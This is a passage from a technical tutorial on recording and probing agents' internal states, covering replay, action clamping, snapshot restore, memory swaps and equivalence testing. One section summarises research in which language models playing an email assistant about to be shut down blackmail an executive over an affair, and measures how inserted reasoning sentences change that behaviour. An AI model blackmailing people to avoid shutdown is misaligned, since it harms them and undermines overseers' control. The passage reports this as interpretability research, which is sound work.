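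If she instead prescribes right or left by tossing a coin at every step, her runs cover everything the agent might do, and the weighted average is correct in principle. But a few runs get enormous weights. The weight at each step is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a move to the right and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a move to the left, so the average squared weight per step is

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36

Over 50 steps this becomes 1.36⁵⁰, or about 4.8 million. As a rough guide, she would need that many clamped runs to match the information in one on-policy run. For a five-step clamp, the figure is 1.36⁵, or about 4.7, which is feasible. After a long clamp, it is better to report the result as describing the agent under those prescribed actions.

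### Giving two agents the same history

Prescribed actions are also useful for comparing two agents that would otherwise have different experiences. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained recurrent networks with agents that calculate the optimal action. Some of the tasks are two-armed bandits, in which the agent makes 20 choices between two levers whose average payouts it must learn. When the payouts are all-or-nothing, the optimal agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each lever.

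If both agents had chosen their own actions, they would have pulled different levers and received different rewards, and that alone would have made their internal states differ. Mikulik and colleagues therefore let the trained network play and fed its actions and rewards to the optimal agent. This was a replay rather than a live clamp, because the optimal agent's own choices had no effect. A clamp that produced the same rewards would have given the same states. Using another agent's actions did not distort the optimal agent's counts of successes and failures, because those counts depend on which lever was pulled and what reward followed, not on which agent chose it.

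They then trained a small neural network to translate each agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states produced the right behaviour. Translation from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well, but states translated in the other direction didn't always reproduce the optimal agent's behaviour accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks store more information than the task requires. In a coin-prediction task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states.

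In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that could be mapped well onto optimal ones, probably because a large random recurrent network gives almost every history its own state. This is a known problem with flexible maps, and matching the histories doesn't solve it.

The stream always came from the fully trained network, even in analyses of networks partway through training. Every network received the same inputs, so differences between their states couldn't come from different experiences. But a partly trained network would have pulled the levers differently, so its scores describe how it responds to the results of the fully trained network's choices rather than its own.

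*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used the same method in the opposite direction, with the optimal agent generating the stream and the trained networks receiving it. The paper tested whether a network learns better internal states if it also has to predict its next observation and reward, an idea from predictive coding, a theory of how the brain works. In the two-armed bandit, the error in translating optimal states into those of a small layer near the output was 0.008 for the predictive networks and 0.054 for ordinary recurrent agents.

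The gap was much wider, 0.023 against 0.513, in a bandit with eleven levers. One of the first ten levers pays 5, the other nine pay 1, and the eleventh pays little but reveals which lever pays 5. The optimal agent pulls the eleventh lever once and then always pulls the lever that pays 5. The ordinary agents learned to pull the eleventh lever first but didn't use the information consistently, so a stream of optimal play was partly unfamiliar to them. Kuo and colleagues attribute the gap to poor representations, but unfamiliar inputs may account for some of it. Calculating the log-probability of the optimal actions under each network would show how unfamiliar those actions were. Repeating the comparison on each network's own stream would show whether the gap remains.

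*REVEAL* (2026) does something similar with language models. It runs stored traces from leading models through a different, frozen model and collects that model's internal states. From these it builds a steering direction, an adjustment that it applies to the frozen model before each response in live interaction. Although the final test is live, the recorded states may come from actions the frozen model would not have chosen.

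### Inserting sentences into a model's reasoning

The best evidence that actions imposed on an agent can have different effects from its own comes from language models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. Inserting a sentence therefore clamps the model's action at a single step, and the model receives the executed action as input.

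In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models playing an email assistant. The assistant is about to be shut down and has discovered that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concern, a wish to pause and the like. The researchers wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. They got the rest by having the model continue its own reasoning many times from the insertion point and keeping continuations with the intended meaning.

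The first three kinds barely changed the rate of blackmail, or the rate of whistleblowing in a second scenario. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted sentences at influential points or at random ones.

The researchers also classified each insertion's immediate effect on the reasoning. These effects differed less, and the table gives the percentage of insertions that had no immediate effect.

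| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, 62% to 65% of the foreign sentences changed the plan immediately, compared with 67% of the resampled ones. The changes made by foreign sentences apparently didn't last long enough to affect the outcome. On mathematics problems, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

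*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of recovery "prefill resistance": a model's tendency to drift back towards its usual behaviour after someone has inserted text into its output, even if it doesn't point out the insertion. The paper separately measures whether a model can identify the inserted text when asked. It also warns that a model may reject an inserted sentence because the content is harmful, without detecting that someone else wrote it.

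All of these results concern what models write. A model could encode a foreign sentence well and then disregard it, so the results don't show that such a sentence weakens any encoding. For probing, they are still a reason to suspect that an agent's response to a prescribed action depends on how natural that action was.

### Choosing actions the agent would have taken

*Thought Branches* suggests a remedy, which is to prescribe only actions that the agent might have produced itself. At the chosen moment, the researcher samples actions from the agent's policy until one suits her experiment, then executes it. An action with a probability of 0.1 takes ten draws on average.

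Setting a minimum probability is simpler but may not be enough. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences using the model's log-probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled sentences. A sequence can be highly probable and still unlike anything the agent usually does, as with the 50 moves to the right.

The remedy introduces a selection bias if the agent's willingness to take an action depends on the encoding under study. To invent a case, suppose an agent's memory of the cue is strong at half of all moments and weak at the other half. A probe is right 95% of the time when the memory is strong and 65% when it is weak, which averages 80%. The agent stops walking with probability 0.1 when its memory is strong and 0.5 when it is weak. A researcher who wants to study stopping draws one proposal at each moment and keeps the moments when it is to stop. Five-sixths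 of these are moments of weak memory, so the probe's accuracy is

(5/6) × 65% + (1/6) × 95% = 70%

Stopping appears to lower the average by 10 percentage points, although it has no effect on the memory. Weighting each selected moment by 1/π, which gives strong moments a weight of 10 and weak ones a weight of 2, brings the average back to 80%. The weighting works because the clamp lasts one step. Over 50 steps, it would fail for the same reason as before.

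A similar bias may have favored the resampled sentences in *Thought Branches*. A model produces a sentence of doubt only where it is at least somewhat inclined to doubt, while a researcher can insert a handwritten one anywhere. Resampled sentences can also refer to the current plan. One called the preceding idea "speculative", whereas a typical handwritten sentence just said the model wasn't sure. Some of the difference in effect may therefore come from where the sentences occurred and what they said.

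Randomising the action avoids the bias. The researcher finds moments when the agent gives both stopping and walking a probability of at least 0.2, then tosses a coin to decide which one the environment executes. On average, the two groups have the same mixture of strong and weak memories, and neither action is one the agent was very unlikely to take. Her result applies only to moments when the agent was undecided, which, with the probabilities above, excludes every moment when its memory was strong.

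Longer sequences can reveal the cue through the reported actions, as stored actions can under replay, if the experimenter picks a sequence for each maze that the agent would be likely to produce there. She should instead choose sequences that are about equally probable in both mazes, and run each sequence in both.

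## Can the recording resume from a saved state and let the agent act freely?

State restore lets the agent choose its own actions, unlike an action clamp. The researcher saves a snapshot of the environment and the agent during a live run and loads it later, and the agent continues from there. This gives her a known starting point, as in replay, but everything recorded after it is on-policy.

### What the snapshot has to contain

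The best moment to save is between two steps, when the environment has produced its next observation but the agent hasn't received it. The snapshot is then

z_t = (s_(t+1), h_t, x_(t+1), g_t)

Here s_(t+1) is the state of the environment, h_t is the agent's hidden state, and g_t contains the internal states of all the random-number generators. The agent's next inputs, x_(t+1), are the new observation, its last action and, in some agents, the last reward.

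1. Pause the live run between steps and save z_t, along with the agent's weights and the environment's settings.
2. Later, load the same weights and settings and write all four parts of z_t back.
3. Give the agent the waiting inputs, so that it updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
4. Execute that action and continue as in any live run, recording the activations.

The environment's state may include more than the researcher expects. The *Simulation* documentation for MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, defines an "integration state" that holds every input to the physics. Two copies with the same integration state produce identical output. It includes positions, velocities, the time, the current control signals and a buffer of past signals for devices with delays. It also includes the accelerations from the previous step, which the simulator uses as a first guess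 when it solves for contact forces. Leaving them out has a negligible effect on the next step, but in many physical systems such small differences grow exponentially. MuJoCo can also stop simulating objects that have come to rest. An ordinary restore starts simulating them again, so the researcher has to copy the simulator's whole data structure to keep them inactive.

Researchers often train agents on Atari games using an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). By default, ALE repeats the previously executed action instead of the agent's chosen one on a quarter of frames, according to its *Environment Specifications*. The snapshot therefore needs the emulator's random-number state and the last executed action, which may not be the one the agent last chose.

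| Missing from the snapshot | What goes wrong after the restore |
|---|---|
| Random-number state | The run matches the original until a random draw comes out differently. |
| Waiting observation | The agent misses an observation, and an agent that counts its steps may be one step behind from then on. |
| Last executed action (Atari) | The emulator may repeat the wrong action. |
| Previous accelerations (MuJoCo) | A tiny difference appears and may grow until the two runs separate. |
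| Earlier frames, for agents that receive a stack of them | The first few inputs are wrong. |

### Checking an unchanged restore

Before changing anything, the researcher should restore the snapshot exactly and compare the continuation with the original run. The observations, actions, rewards and hidden states should match until the end of the episode. If the snapshot is complete, they match by the same induction as for self-replay, except that the environment now has to reproduce the observations itself.

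ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State* gives code that saves a state, restores it and confirms that the two arrays match. This check isn't enough, because it can't detect anything missing from the array, such as an external random-number generator, which the guide warns users to reset separately.

Restoring immediately after saving is also too easy a test, because anything the snapshot left out is still in memory with the right value. The researcher should run a different episode in between, or load the snapshot in a new process. Some simulators make this simple. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes how to copy a whole simulated scene, hand it to another process and step it forward exactly as the original would have gone.

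### Branching from one moment

Once the unchanged restore works, the researcher can load the same snapshot many times with a new random seed each time. Each continuation is called a branch. The plangym library, which wraps the Atari emulator, has a setting that either saves the emulator's random seed with the state or leaves it out to make the environment stochastic.

Branching from a saved state lets a researcher separate the effect of a bad starting state from the effect of replayed inputs. Suppose a probe fails to read a cue from the agent's activations when the agent is fed a human player's log. She restores a snapshot in which the agent still holds the cue and records the player continuing from there. She then starts two copies of the agent from the saved hidden state. One acts for itself in the restored environment, and the other receives the player's new log. If the probe reads the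 cue for 30 steps in the first copy but only 5 in the second, a blank or stale starting state can't explain the difference. The cause could be either the player's behaviour or the agent's lack of control over its inputs. Running a third copy in a live environment with the player's actions prescribed may separate these two explanations.

However, the branches soon stop being comparable step by step. If an Atari agent always chooses an action different from the one last executed, the chance that both branches repeat the last action or neither does is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 per frame. The chance that they match in this way for ten frames in a row is 0.625¹⁰, or 0.9%. The hidden states in the two branches are identical until the inputs first differ, so the second branch adds no information before then. Much later, the branches are little more than separate episodes. A short window after the split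 is the most useful part for comparing conditions.

To compare branches at later moments, the researcher can match them by event. In the stochastic T-Maze, where random slips delay the agent, she would compare hidden states when the agent first observes the junction in each branch, even if that happens at step 50 in one and step 80 in another. She should also report how many branches never reach the event, because the branches that do may be the ones where the agent's memory is best.

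Branches from the same snapshot share a past, so they are not independent tests, and adding snapshots reduces the standard error of the average much more than adding branches to each snapshot. Suppose the strength of an encoding has a variance of 1 between snapshots and another 1 between branches of the same snapshot. With 10 snapshots and 100 branches each, the standard error is √(1/10 + 1/1,000) = 0.32. With 100 snapshots and 10 branches each, it is √(1/100 + 1/1,000) = 0.10.

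### Restoring only the agent or only the environment

Running the agent in a live environment doesn't help if its memory isn't restored too. If the researcher restores a T-Maze at step 25 but starts the agent from a blank hidden state, the agent has no memory of the cue, just as in the replayed fragment.

The opposite mistake is to restore the agent's state but reset the environment. The agent then starts a new maze with its memory from the middle of the old one, and half the time the new road sign contradicts the cue it remembers. If it tracks its position by counting steps, its estimate is 25 cells too high. A position probe trained on normal runs would probably fail, even though the agent counts correctly and its activations are recorded correctly.

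Any such mismatch may put the agent in a situation it never met in training, which makes the results hard to interpret if the mismatch is accidental. Researchers can learn a lot from deliberately introducing a mismatch if they control exactly which part of the snapshot is mismatched.

### Exchanging memories in the T-Maze

Suppose a researcher has two live runs of an agent that solves the 50-step T-Maze every time, one with the Up cue and one with the Down cue, and saves both at step 25. In both runs, the agent is in the same corridor cell, its last action was Right, and its next observation is Corridor. The snapshots differ only in the hidden state and in which side of the junction has the goal. She swaps only the hidden states and lets both agents continue.

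The table gives the turns that two kinds of agent should make, which were derived rather than measured. One kind keeps the cue in its hidden state. The other is the agent from the three-lane corridor, which stores the cue only in its choice of lane.

| Restored maze | Source of the hidden state | Agent that remembers the cue | Agent that relies on its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | The same run | Up | Up |
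| Up | Another Up run | Up | Up |
| Up | A Down run | **Down** | Up |
| Down | An Up run | **Up** | Down |

If the turn changes, the hidden state must have carried the cue, because nothing else reaching the agent has changed. The agent must also use that information, because replacing it changed what the agent did. Decoding can show only that the information is there. If units A and B both hold the cue but only A affects the turn, a probe on B would be right every time, even though removing B wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

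An exchange that only damaged the memory would leave the agent guessing, with an average reward of 1.95, whereas after a clean exchange the agent turns the wrong way every time and earns −0.1. The exchange between two Up runs is a further control because it replaces the hidden state without changing the cue.

An agent that picks its actions at random needs more runs. Suppose it turns the wrong way 5% of the time without the exchange. If the exchange had no effect, the agent would turn the wrong way in five or more of 20 exchanged runs only about 0.3% of the time.

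In richer environments, two hidden states usually differ in much more than the cue. The researcher can choose pairs of runs that match in position, step number and recent observations. She can also exchange only the part that a linear probe reads:

h_new = h_Up + ((w·h_Down − w·h_Up) / ‖w‖²) w

Since w·h_new = w·h_Down, the probe now gives the Down run's score, while everything perpendicular to w still comes from the Up run. If the agent's turn changes, the agent uses the probe's direction or something else this change affects. If the turn changes only when she swaps the whole state, the agent uses the cue, but the probe found a copy with too little influence on the turn, as with unit B. Moving the state the same distance in random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size affects the turn.

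The hidden state may contain the cue even if exchanging the whole state doesn't change the agent's turn. The agent may ignore the cue, store a second copy outside the exchanged activations, or recover it from the environment, as the lane-based agent does.

An exchange could also test a replayed recording, though this is a proposal rather than a published result. The researcher replays a log from a Down maze, takes the hidden state the agent reaches just before the junction, and puts it into live snapshots of both mazes at that point. If the agent turns down in both, the cue survived replay in a form the agent can use, even if the on-policy probe misses it. If a new probe finds the cue but the agent's turn doesn't match it, replay may have left the cue in a form the agent can't use.

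### A blind agent's memory in a second agent

The closest published experiment moved memories between two different networks. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The blind agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, but nothing about walls or furniture. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their SPL averaged 62.9%. This score is zero for a failed episode and otherwise equals the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken.

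When an agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent with the same architecture but its own weights. They put the second agent at the original starting point and gave it the same goal. Its SPL was 85.0%.

Only part of that 22-point improvement came from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues dropped the episodes in which the first agent failed, which alone would raise the first agent's own SPL to about 66% (62.9/0.951). They also ran two controls, in which the second agent started with either a memory of all zeros or the memory of an untrained network moved along the first agent's path. The second agent did better with the trained agent's memory than in either control, by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success rate, so 13 points is the better estimate of what the memory contributed to SPL. The untrained network's memory was no better than zeros, which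 suggests that the first agent had learned to store useful information.

The second agent left out detours the first had made and cut through places the first had never visited. On episodes where the first agent's path had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that path. The memory was equally useful for travelling from the goal back to the start, and the average distance on those return trips was 0.55 metres.

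Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The decoded and true maps overlapped by an average of 32.5% of their combined area, compared with 12.5% for maps decoded from an untrained agent's memory. The result didn't clearly extend to agents with a depth camera, where maps from untrained memory scored slightly better on the same measure and worse on another.

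However, the second agent had learned during training to read transplanted memories, so it resembles a very flexible probe whose output is a path. Its success shows that the memory contains information about the house, but not that the first agent would have used that information in the same way. In the T-Maze exchange, the same weights read both memories, so a changed turn is stronger evidence about the agent under study.

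A separate experiment tested how much the first agent relied on its past. At every step, the researchers rebuilt its memory from a blank state using only the last k observations, then let it act from that burned-in memory. With k = 1 it almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000. R2D2's 40-step burn-in would have been far too short for these agents. The rebuilt memories were unlike those the agent had trained with, which probably made the shorter windows look worse. Agents trained with a fixed window did better, but even a window of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train, didn't match unlimited memory.

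### Language-model agents that use tools

A coding agent changes files, installs packages and starts programs. The researcher can restore the model's context from the stored tokens, but the rest of the snapshot is state outside the model, such as these files and running programs.

Restoring only the conversation creates the same mismatch as restoring only the T-Maze agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPROUT* that the environment is then inconsistent with the agent's context. Restoring the working directory as well still misses packages that the agent installed elsewhere. Their system, built to give coding agents more useful training attempts, saves the whole filesystem after each turn, along with the matching context. It saves only between turns because a turn may contain several commands. Partway through a turn, the model has already committed to the remaining commands,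 so there is no context from which it could choose differently.

Forbidding background processes avoids the need to save the computer's memory, because everything that lasts from one turn to the next is then on disk. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets similar conditions. Each action has to run as a new process, and later actions can't depend on open network connections, an interactive shell or variables in a running Python session. If a task breaks these rules, the system keeps the original environment running instead of rebuilding it. *DeltaBox* (2026) takes a more general approach and saves the running processes along with the files. It does this while the agent waits for the model's reply, and it keeps the connection to the model in a separate program so that saving doesn't interrupt the request.

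Restoring a saved state cannot reverse what happened outside the controlled environment. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore the agent's context and working directory, but they state that they cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or changes to the state of outside programs. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a real flight, and the researcher then restores a snapshot from before the booking. The context still lists a free seat, but the airline's website now shows none, so the branch starts with a context that no longer matches the outside world.

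She could replace the website with a simulated one that she can also restore, or she could feed in the website's recorded responses. With recorded responses, that part of the environment is a replay and won't react to anything new the agent does. She shouldn't rebuild the snapshot by executing the earlier actions again, because that would make a second booking. Zhuang and colleagues avoid this by restoring the earlier outputs and tool results from a log.

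Recovery systems may also add material that a recording study has to leave out. *AgentRewind* inserts a summary of the failed attempt into the restored context, and *SPROUT* can begin a branch with a turn written using test results. These additions help the agent succeed, but they make the model start from activations it never had in the original run.

### Swapping the records in an agent's memory

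Some agents keep notes outside the model, such as a log of what they tried and how well it worked. Researchers can alter that log much as they would exchange hidden states. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a history of 24 past choices among four ways of selecting data for a classifier, each with its score, and asked it to choose again. They then changed one aspect of the history at a time and kept the question the same.

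Swapping scores between actions changed about 81% of the model's decisions, after a correction for variation between repeated calls. Moving each action together with its score to a different place in the list changed no decisions, and renaming the actions consistently in both the history and the question had no effect either. The first change resembles exchanging the cue in the T-Maze, and the other two resemble the control exchange between runs with the same cue. Together, the results show that the model's choices depended on which action had which score.

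The false scores still affected the model's results after it could collect new evidence. In another task, it ran three new experiments before submitting a final design. Its designs had an average test score of 0.618 with the true history and 0.359 with the swapped one. A code-debugging agent recovered better. The swap changed its first choice in 60% of cases but its final submission in only 17%.

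Xu and colleagues didn't record activations, so their results concern how the model used the scores, not where or how it encoded them. But one of their experiments with small networks is a warning for anyone who edits a log before replaying it. They trained five pairs of memory systems. In each pair, one system added up the scores for every action and the other was recurrent, and both made identical decisions on the original histories and with empty memories. Moving intact action-score pairs around never changed the additive systems' decisions, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the recurrent systems' decisions, even though the totals they had learned to compare stayed the same.

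## What do the combined results say about the missing feature?

A single check rarely explains why a probe fails on a replayed recording, but a few checks together usually can. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort and stop once the results explain the failure.

1. Count the episodes and labels in the replayed test set. If one label is missing, or the confidence interval includes both chance and a good score, stop and collect more data.
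2. Run self-replay from the first step of several episodes. This needs a live run with saved hidden states. If the states don't match, stop and repair the software.
3. Decode the feature from on-policy episodes with the same kind of probe and the same amount of data. If this fails too, and the probe can read another feature that the researcher knows is in those activations, stop. She has no evidence of an encoding that replay could have lost.
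4. Fill in the transfer matrix, which takes only computing time. If a new probe does as well on the replayed recording as on-policy, stop, because the encoding is still there.
5. Compare the hidden states and run the two-copy test. If replay from the saved hidden state brings the score back, stop, because the starting state caused the loss.
6. Run the agent with clamped actions or from restored snapshots. This needs a working environment and the most engineering. Stop when changing one link between agent and environment brings the feature back.

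### The decision table

In the table, a probe "fails" if the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is below a limit the researcher chose in advance, and "succeeds" if the lower end is above it. Self-replay matches the live run in every row except the first and last.

| Results | No evidence that the agent encodes the feature | Encoding not formed under replay | Encoding moved to other coordinates | Faulty pipeline | Undecided |
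|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replay doesn't match the live hidden states | | | | ✓ | |
| Probes fail on-policy but can read a known feature there, and behaviour doesn't depend on the missing one | ✓ | | | | |
| Probes fail on-policy, but the agent's behaviour depends on the feature | | | | | ✓ |
| On-policy probe succeeds on-policy; new linear and flexible probes fail on replay | | ✓ | | | |
| On-policy probe succeeds on-policy; a new probe succeeds on replay but scores clearly lower on comparable moments | | ✓ (in part) | | | |
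| On-policy probe succeeds on-policy but fails on replay, where a new probe does equally well | | | ✓ | | |
| Probes fail on-policy but succeed on replay | | | | | ✓ |
| No on-policy recording exists, or an interval includes the limit | | | | | ✓ |

Before accepting the verdict that the encoding moved, the researcher should use the old probe's AUROC to rule out a misplaced threshold.

### Showing that two scores agree

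Several of these verdicts depend on two scores being equal, which an ordinary significance test can't show. Suppose a probe is right in 40 of 50 on-policy episodes and in 36 of 50 different replayed episodes. The gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so p is about 0.35. But the 95% interval runs from −9 to 25 points, so replay may have lowered the probe's accuracy by as much as 25 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one.

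Equivalence testing separates these possibilities. A standard introduction is Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, which describes the "two one-sided tests" procedure. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest gap that would matter to her. If D is the observed gap and SE its standard error, she calculates

t_L = (D + Δ)/SE and t_U = (D − Δ)/SE

The first test checks whether she can reject a true gap of −Δ or lower, and the second checks whether she can reject a gap of Δ or higher. If she can reject both at the 5% level, the scores agree to within the margin. She can reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

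With a margin of 5 points, the example is undetermined, because its 90% interval runs from −6 to 22. A gap of 3 points with a standard error of 1 would be both significantly different from zero and equivalent, because its interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6. In that case, replay would have a real effect that is too small to matter. If the researcher cares only about whether replay lowers the score, she needs only one of the two tests.

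Narrow margins require many episodes. For paired episodes, Lakens's formula gives a sample size of about 8.56(s/Δ)², where Δ is the margin and s is the standard deviation of the difference between an episode's two scores. This assumes a 5% significance level and 80% power when the true difference is zero. If s is 30 points, a margin of 10 points requires 78 episodes and a margin of 5 points requires 309.

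### Choosing the margin

*Conditional equivalence testing* calls the equivalence margin one of the hardest things to define. If it is too wide, a finding of equivalence means nothing, and if it is too narrow, the test will almost never produce one.

The best margins are based on how large an effect would have to be to explain the observation. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they set the margin at 0.1. A change within that margin would be too small to explain the weakness. Similarly, if an agent turns correctly in 97% of mazes, a memory that a probe can read only 60% of the time is a poor explanation of its behaviour, so 60% is a defensible limit.

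When a researcher has no such argument, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. *Two-dimensional reward evaluation in mice* did something close to this. It fixed a margin of 0.1 in discrimination performance in advance, based on the spread in earlier studies, and calculated that a sample of 24 would be enough. Lakens's method gives a small or noisy study a wide margin, so a researcher who uses it should avoid calling the remaining difference unimportant.

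### Episodes, agents and layers

An interval over episodes shows how well the result would hold for new episodes of the same agent, but another agent might store the feature differently, even after identical training. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%, but the distances between images in the last layer shared on average only 44% of their variance between pairs of networks.

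For a claim about agents trained in a certain way, the researcher should therefore calculate one gap per agent and treat each gap as one data point. With n agents, the 95% interval is the average gap plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is now the standard deviation between agents and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Pooling all the episodes instead would make the interval too narrow. For example, if true gaps vary between ten agents with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each agent's measured gap has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the average is √(16/10 + 4/10) = 1.4 points, but ignoring the differences between agents gives 0.6.

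She should also show every agent's result. If the gaps in five agents are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 23 points, the average of 5 describes none of them, because four agents kept the encoding and one lost most of it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single training seed "an anecdote", but papers differ on how many seeds are enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals for average scores on single Atari games needed 20 to 30 training runs to come close to their stated 95% coverage. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, recommends at least 100 runs, although one of its ways of weighting scores gave valid intervals with more than ten. These figures are for comparisons of agents' performance. Probe accuracies may vary less between runs, but this would need checking.

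Testing many features or layers also raises the chance of a false positive. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, so it found activity that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

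*An equivalence test between features lists* applies the Holm correction to equivalence tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/h, where h is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(h − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose tests on four layers give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20. The first two are below their limits of 0.0125 and 0.0167, but 0.030 is above 0.025, so she can claim agreement in only two layers, instead of the three she would have claimed without the correction. For hundreds of tests, it is usually more practical to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of her claims that are false.

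The claim that *every* layer agrees needs no correction for multiple testing, because each layer has to pass its own test. But the claim is hard to establish. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only about 11% of the time.

### An invented diagnosis from start to finish

Every number in this example is invented. An agent solves the 50-step T-Maze. On a tenth of corridor steps, the environment replaces the agent's choice with a random action and tells the agent which action it took, so the agent's path differs between episodes. A researcher has logs of the agent's runs from step 25 onwards, replays them from a hidden state of zeros, and trains a linear probe to read the cue at the last corridor step. On 100 Up and 100 Down test episodes, the probe is right 104 times, or 52%.

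The 90% interval runs from 46% to 58%, entirely below the 60% limit she had set, so the probe fails. With only 50 test episodes, the interval would have run from 40% to 64%, and she couldn't have drawn that conclusion.

She then makes new live recordings and runs self-replay on 20 complete episodes. The largest relative difference in the hidden states is 0.000002, which is about what rounding would produce. This rules out wrong weights, missing inputs and other software faults.

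Next, she trains a probe on the same steps of on-policy episodes, with the same number of episodes for training and testing. It scores 97%, so the agent does encode the cue, and she has enough data to find it. Nine more agents, trained from different seeds, give similar results. The gap between the two recordings averages 45 points, with a 95% interval over agents of 43 to 47.

The probes give no evidence that the cue survives in other coordinates. The on-policy probe scores 50% on the replayed recording, and its AUROC of 0.49 rules out a misplaced threshold as the cause. A small neural network trained on the replayed states scores 51%. The replay-trained linear probe scores 51% on-policy, so it hasn't learned even a faint trace of the cue. If the cue is still encoded, it must be in a form that neither type of probe can read.

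To find out what went wrong, she replays the second half of the new episodes in two copies of the agent, one starting from the hidden state saved at step 25 and the other from zeros. By the last corridor step, the distance between them has shrunk from 90% of a typical state's length to 20%, so most of the second copy's hidden state has recovered, but the cue has not. Along the direction that the on-policy probe reads, the Up and Down averages are 3.8 standard deviations apart in the first copy and indistinguishable in the second. The first copy still gives 97%, although its inputs also come from a file, so the cue is lost here because the replay starts from zeros, not because the inputs are stored.

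Finally, she restores live snapshots from just before the junction. With its own hidden state, the agent turns correctly in 199 of 200 mazes. When she replaces that state with the one from the blank-start replay, the agent always takes the upward turn, which is correct in 100 of the 200. The agent can't recover the cue from the replayed state either, so it is very unlikely that the state holds the cue in an unusual code that only the agent can decode.

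The verdict is that the encoding didn't form under replay, because the blank start discarded the cue.

### When the probe is too weak

Some networks use codes that ordinary probes can't read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. Networks with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so their hidden state at the end of the input must have contained the symbols. But neither a linear probe nor an ordinary neural network could decode the sequence from that state.

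The networks stored each symbol at a different scale. In a simplified version with two symbols, each +1 or −1, the memory could be the first plus a tenth of the second. Its possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign gives the first symbol. The second is +1 at 1.1 and −0.9, and −1 at 0.9 and −1.1, so no single threshold separates its two values. The network outputs the first symbol, receives it back as an input and subtracts it, which leaves the second. A probe that Csordás and colleagues designed for this encoding was 98% accurate.

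The usual probes would have failed both on-policy and under replay, so a researcher who tried only those might have concluded that the network didn't encode the sequence, even though its behaviour shows that it did. Csordás and colleagues also checked that an earlier search for linear codes, which had failed on these small networks, succeeded on control networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs. An agent with this sort of code could be especially vulnerable to a replay that omits past actions, because it would never receive the outputs it needs to subtract. This is an inference, because Csordás and colleagues didn't test replay.

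Behaviour doesn't always provide such a clear warning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used a linear probe to detect when an agent was walking in circles. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of real cycles it detected, was 31.0%. A probe that always answered "yes" scored 12.8%, which implies that the agent was in a cycle about 7% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle. But the score is more than twice the baseline, and they report no nonlinear probe for this feature, so the evidence supports a weaker claim. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* draws more cautious conclusions about an agent that plays Mini PacMan. It reports "little evidence" of one concept and suggests that low scores elsewhere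 may mean the probed concepts are merely correlated with the ones the agent uses to plan.

### When the agent rarely needs the feature

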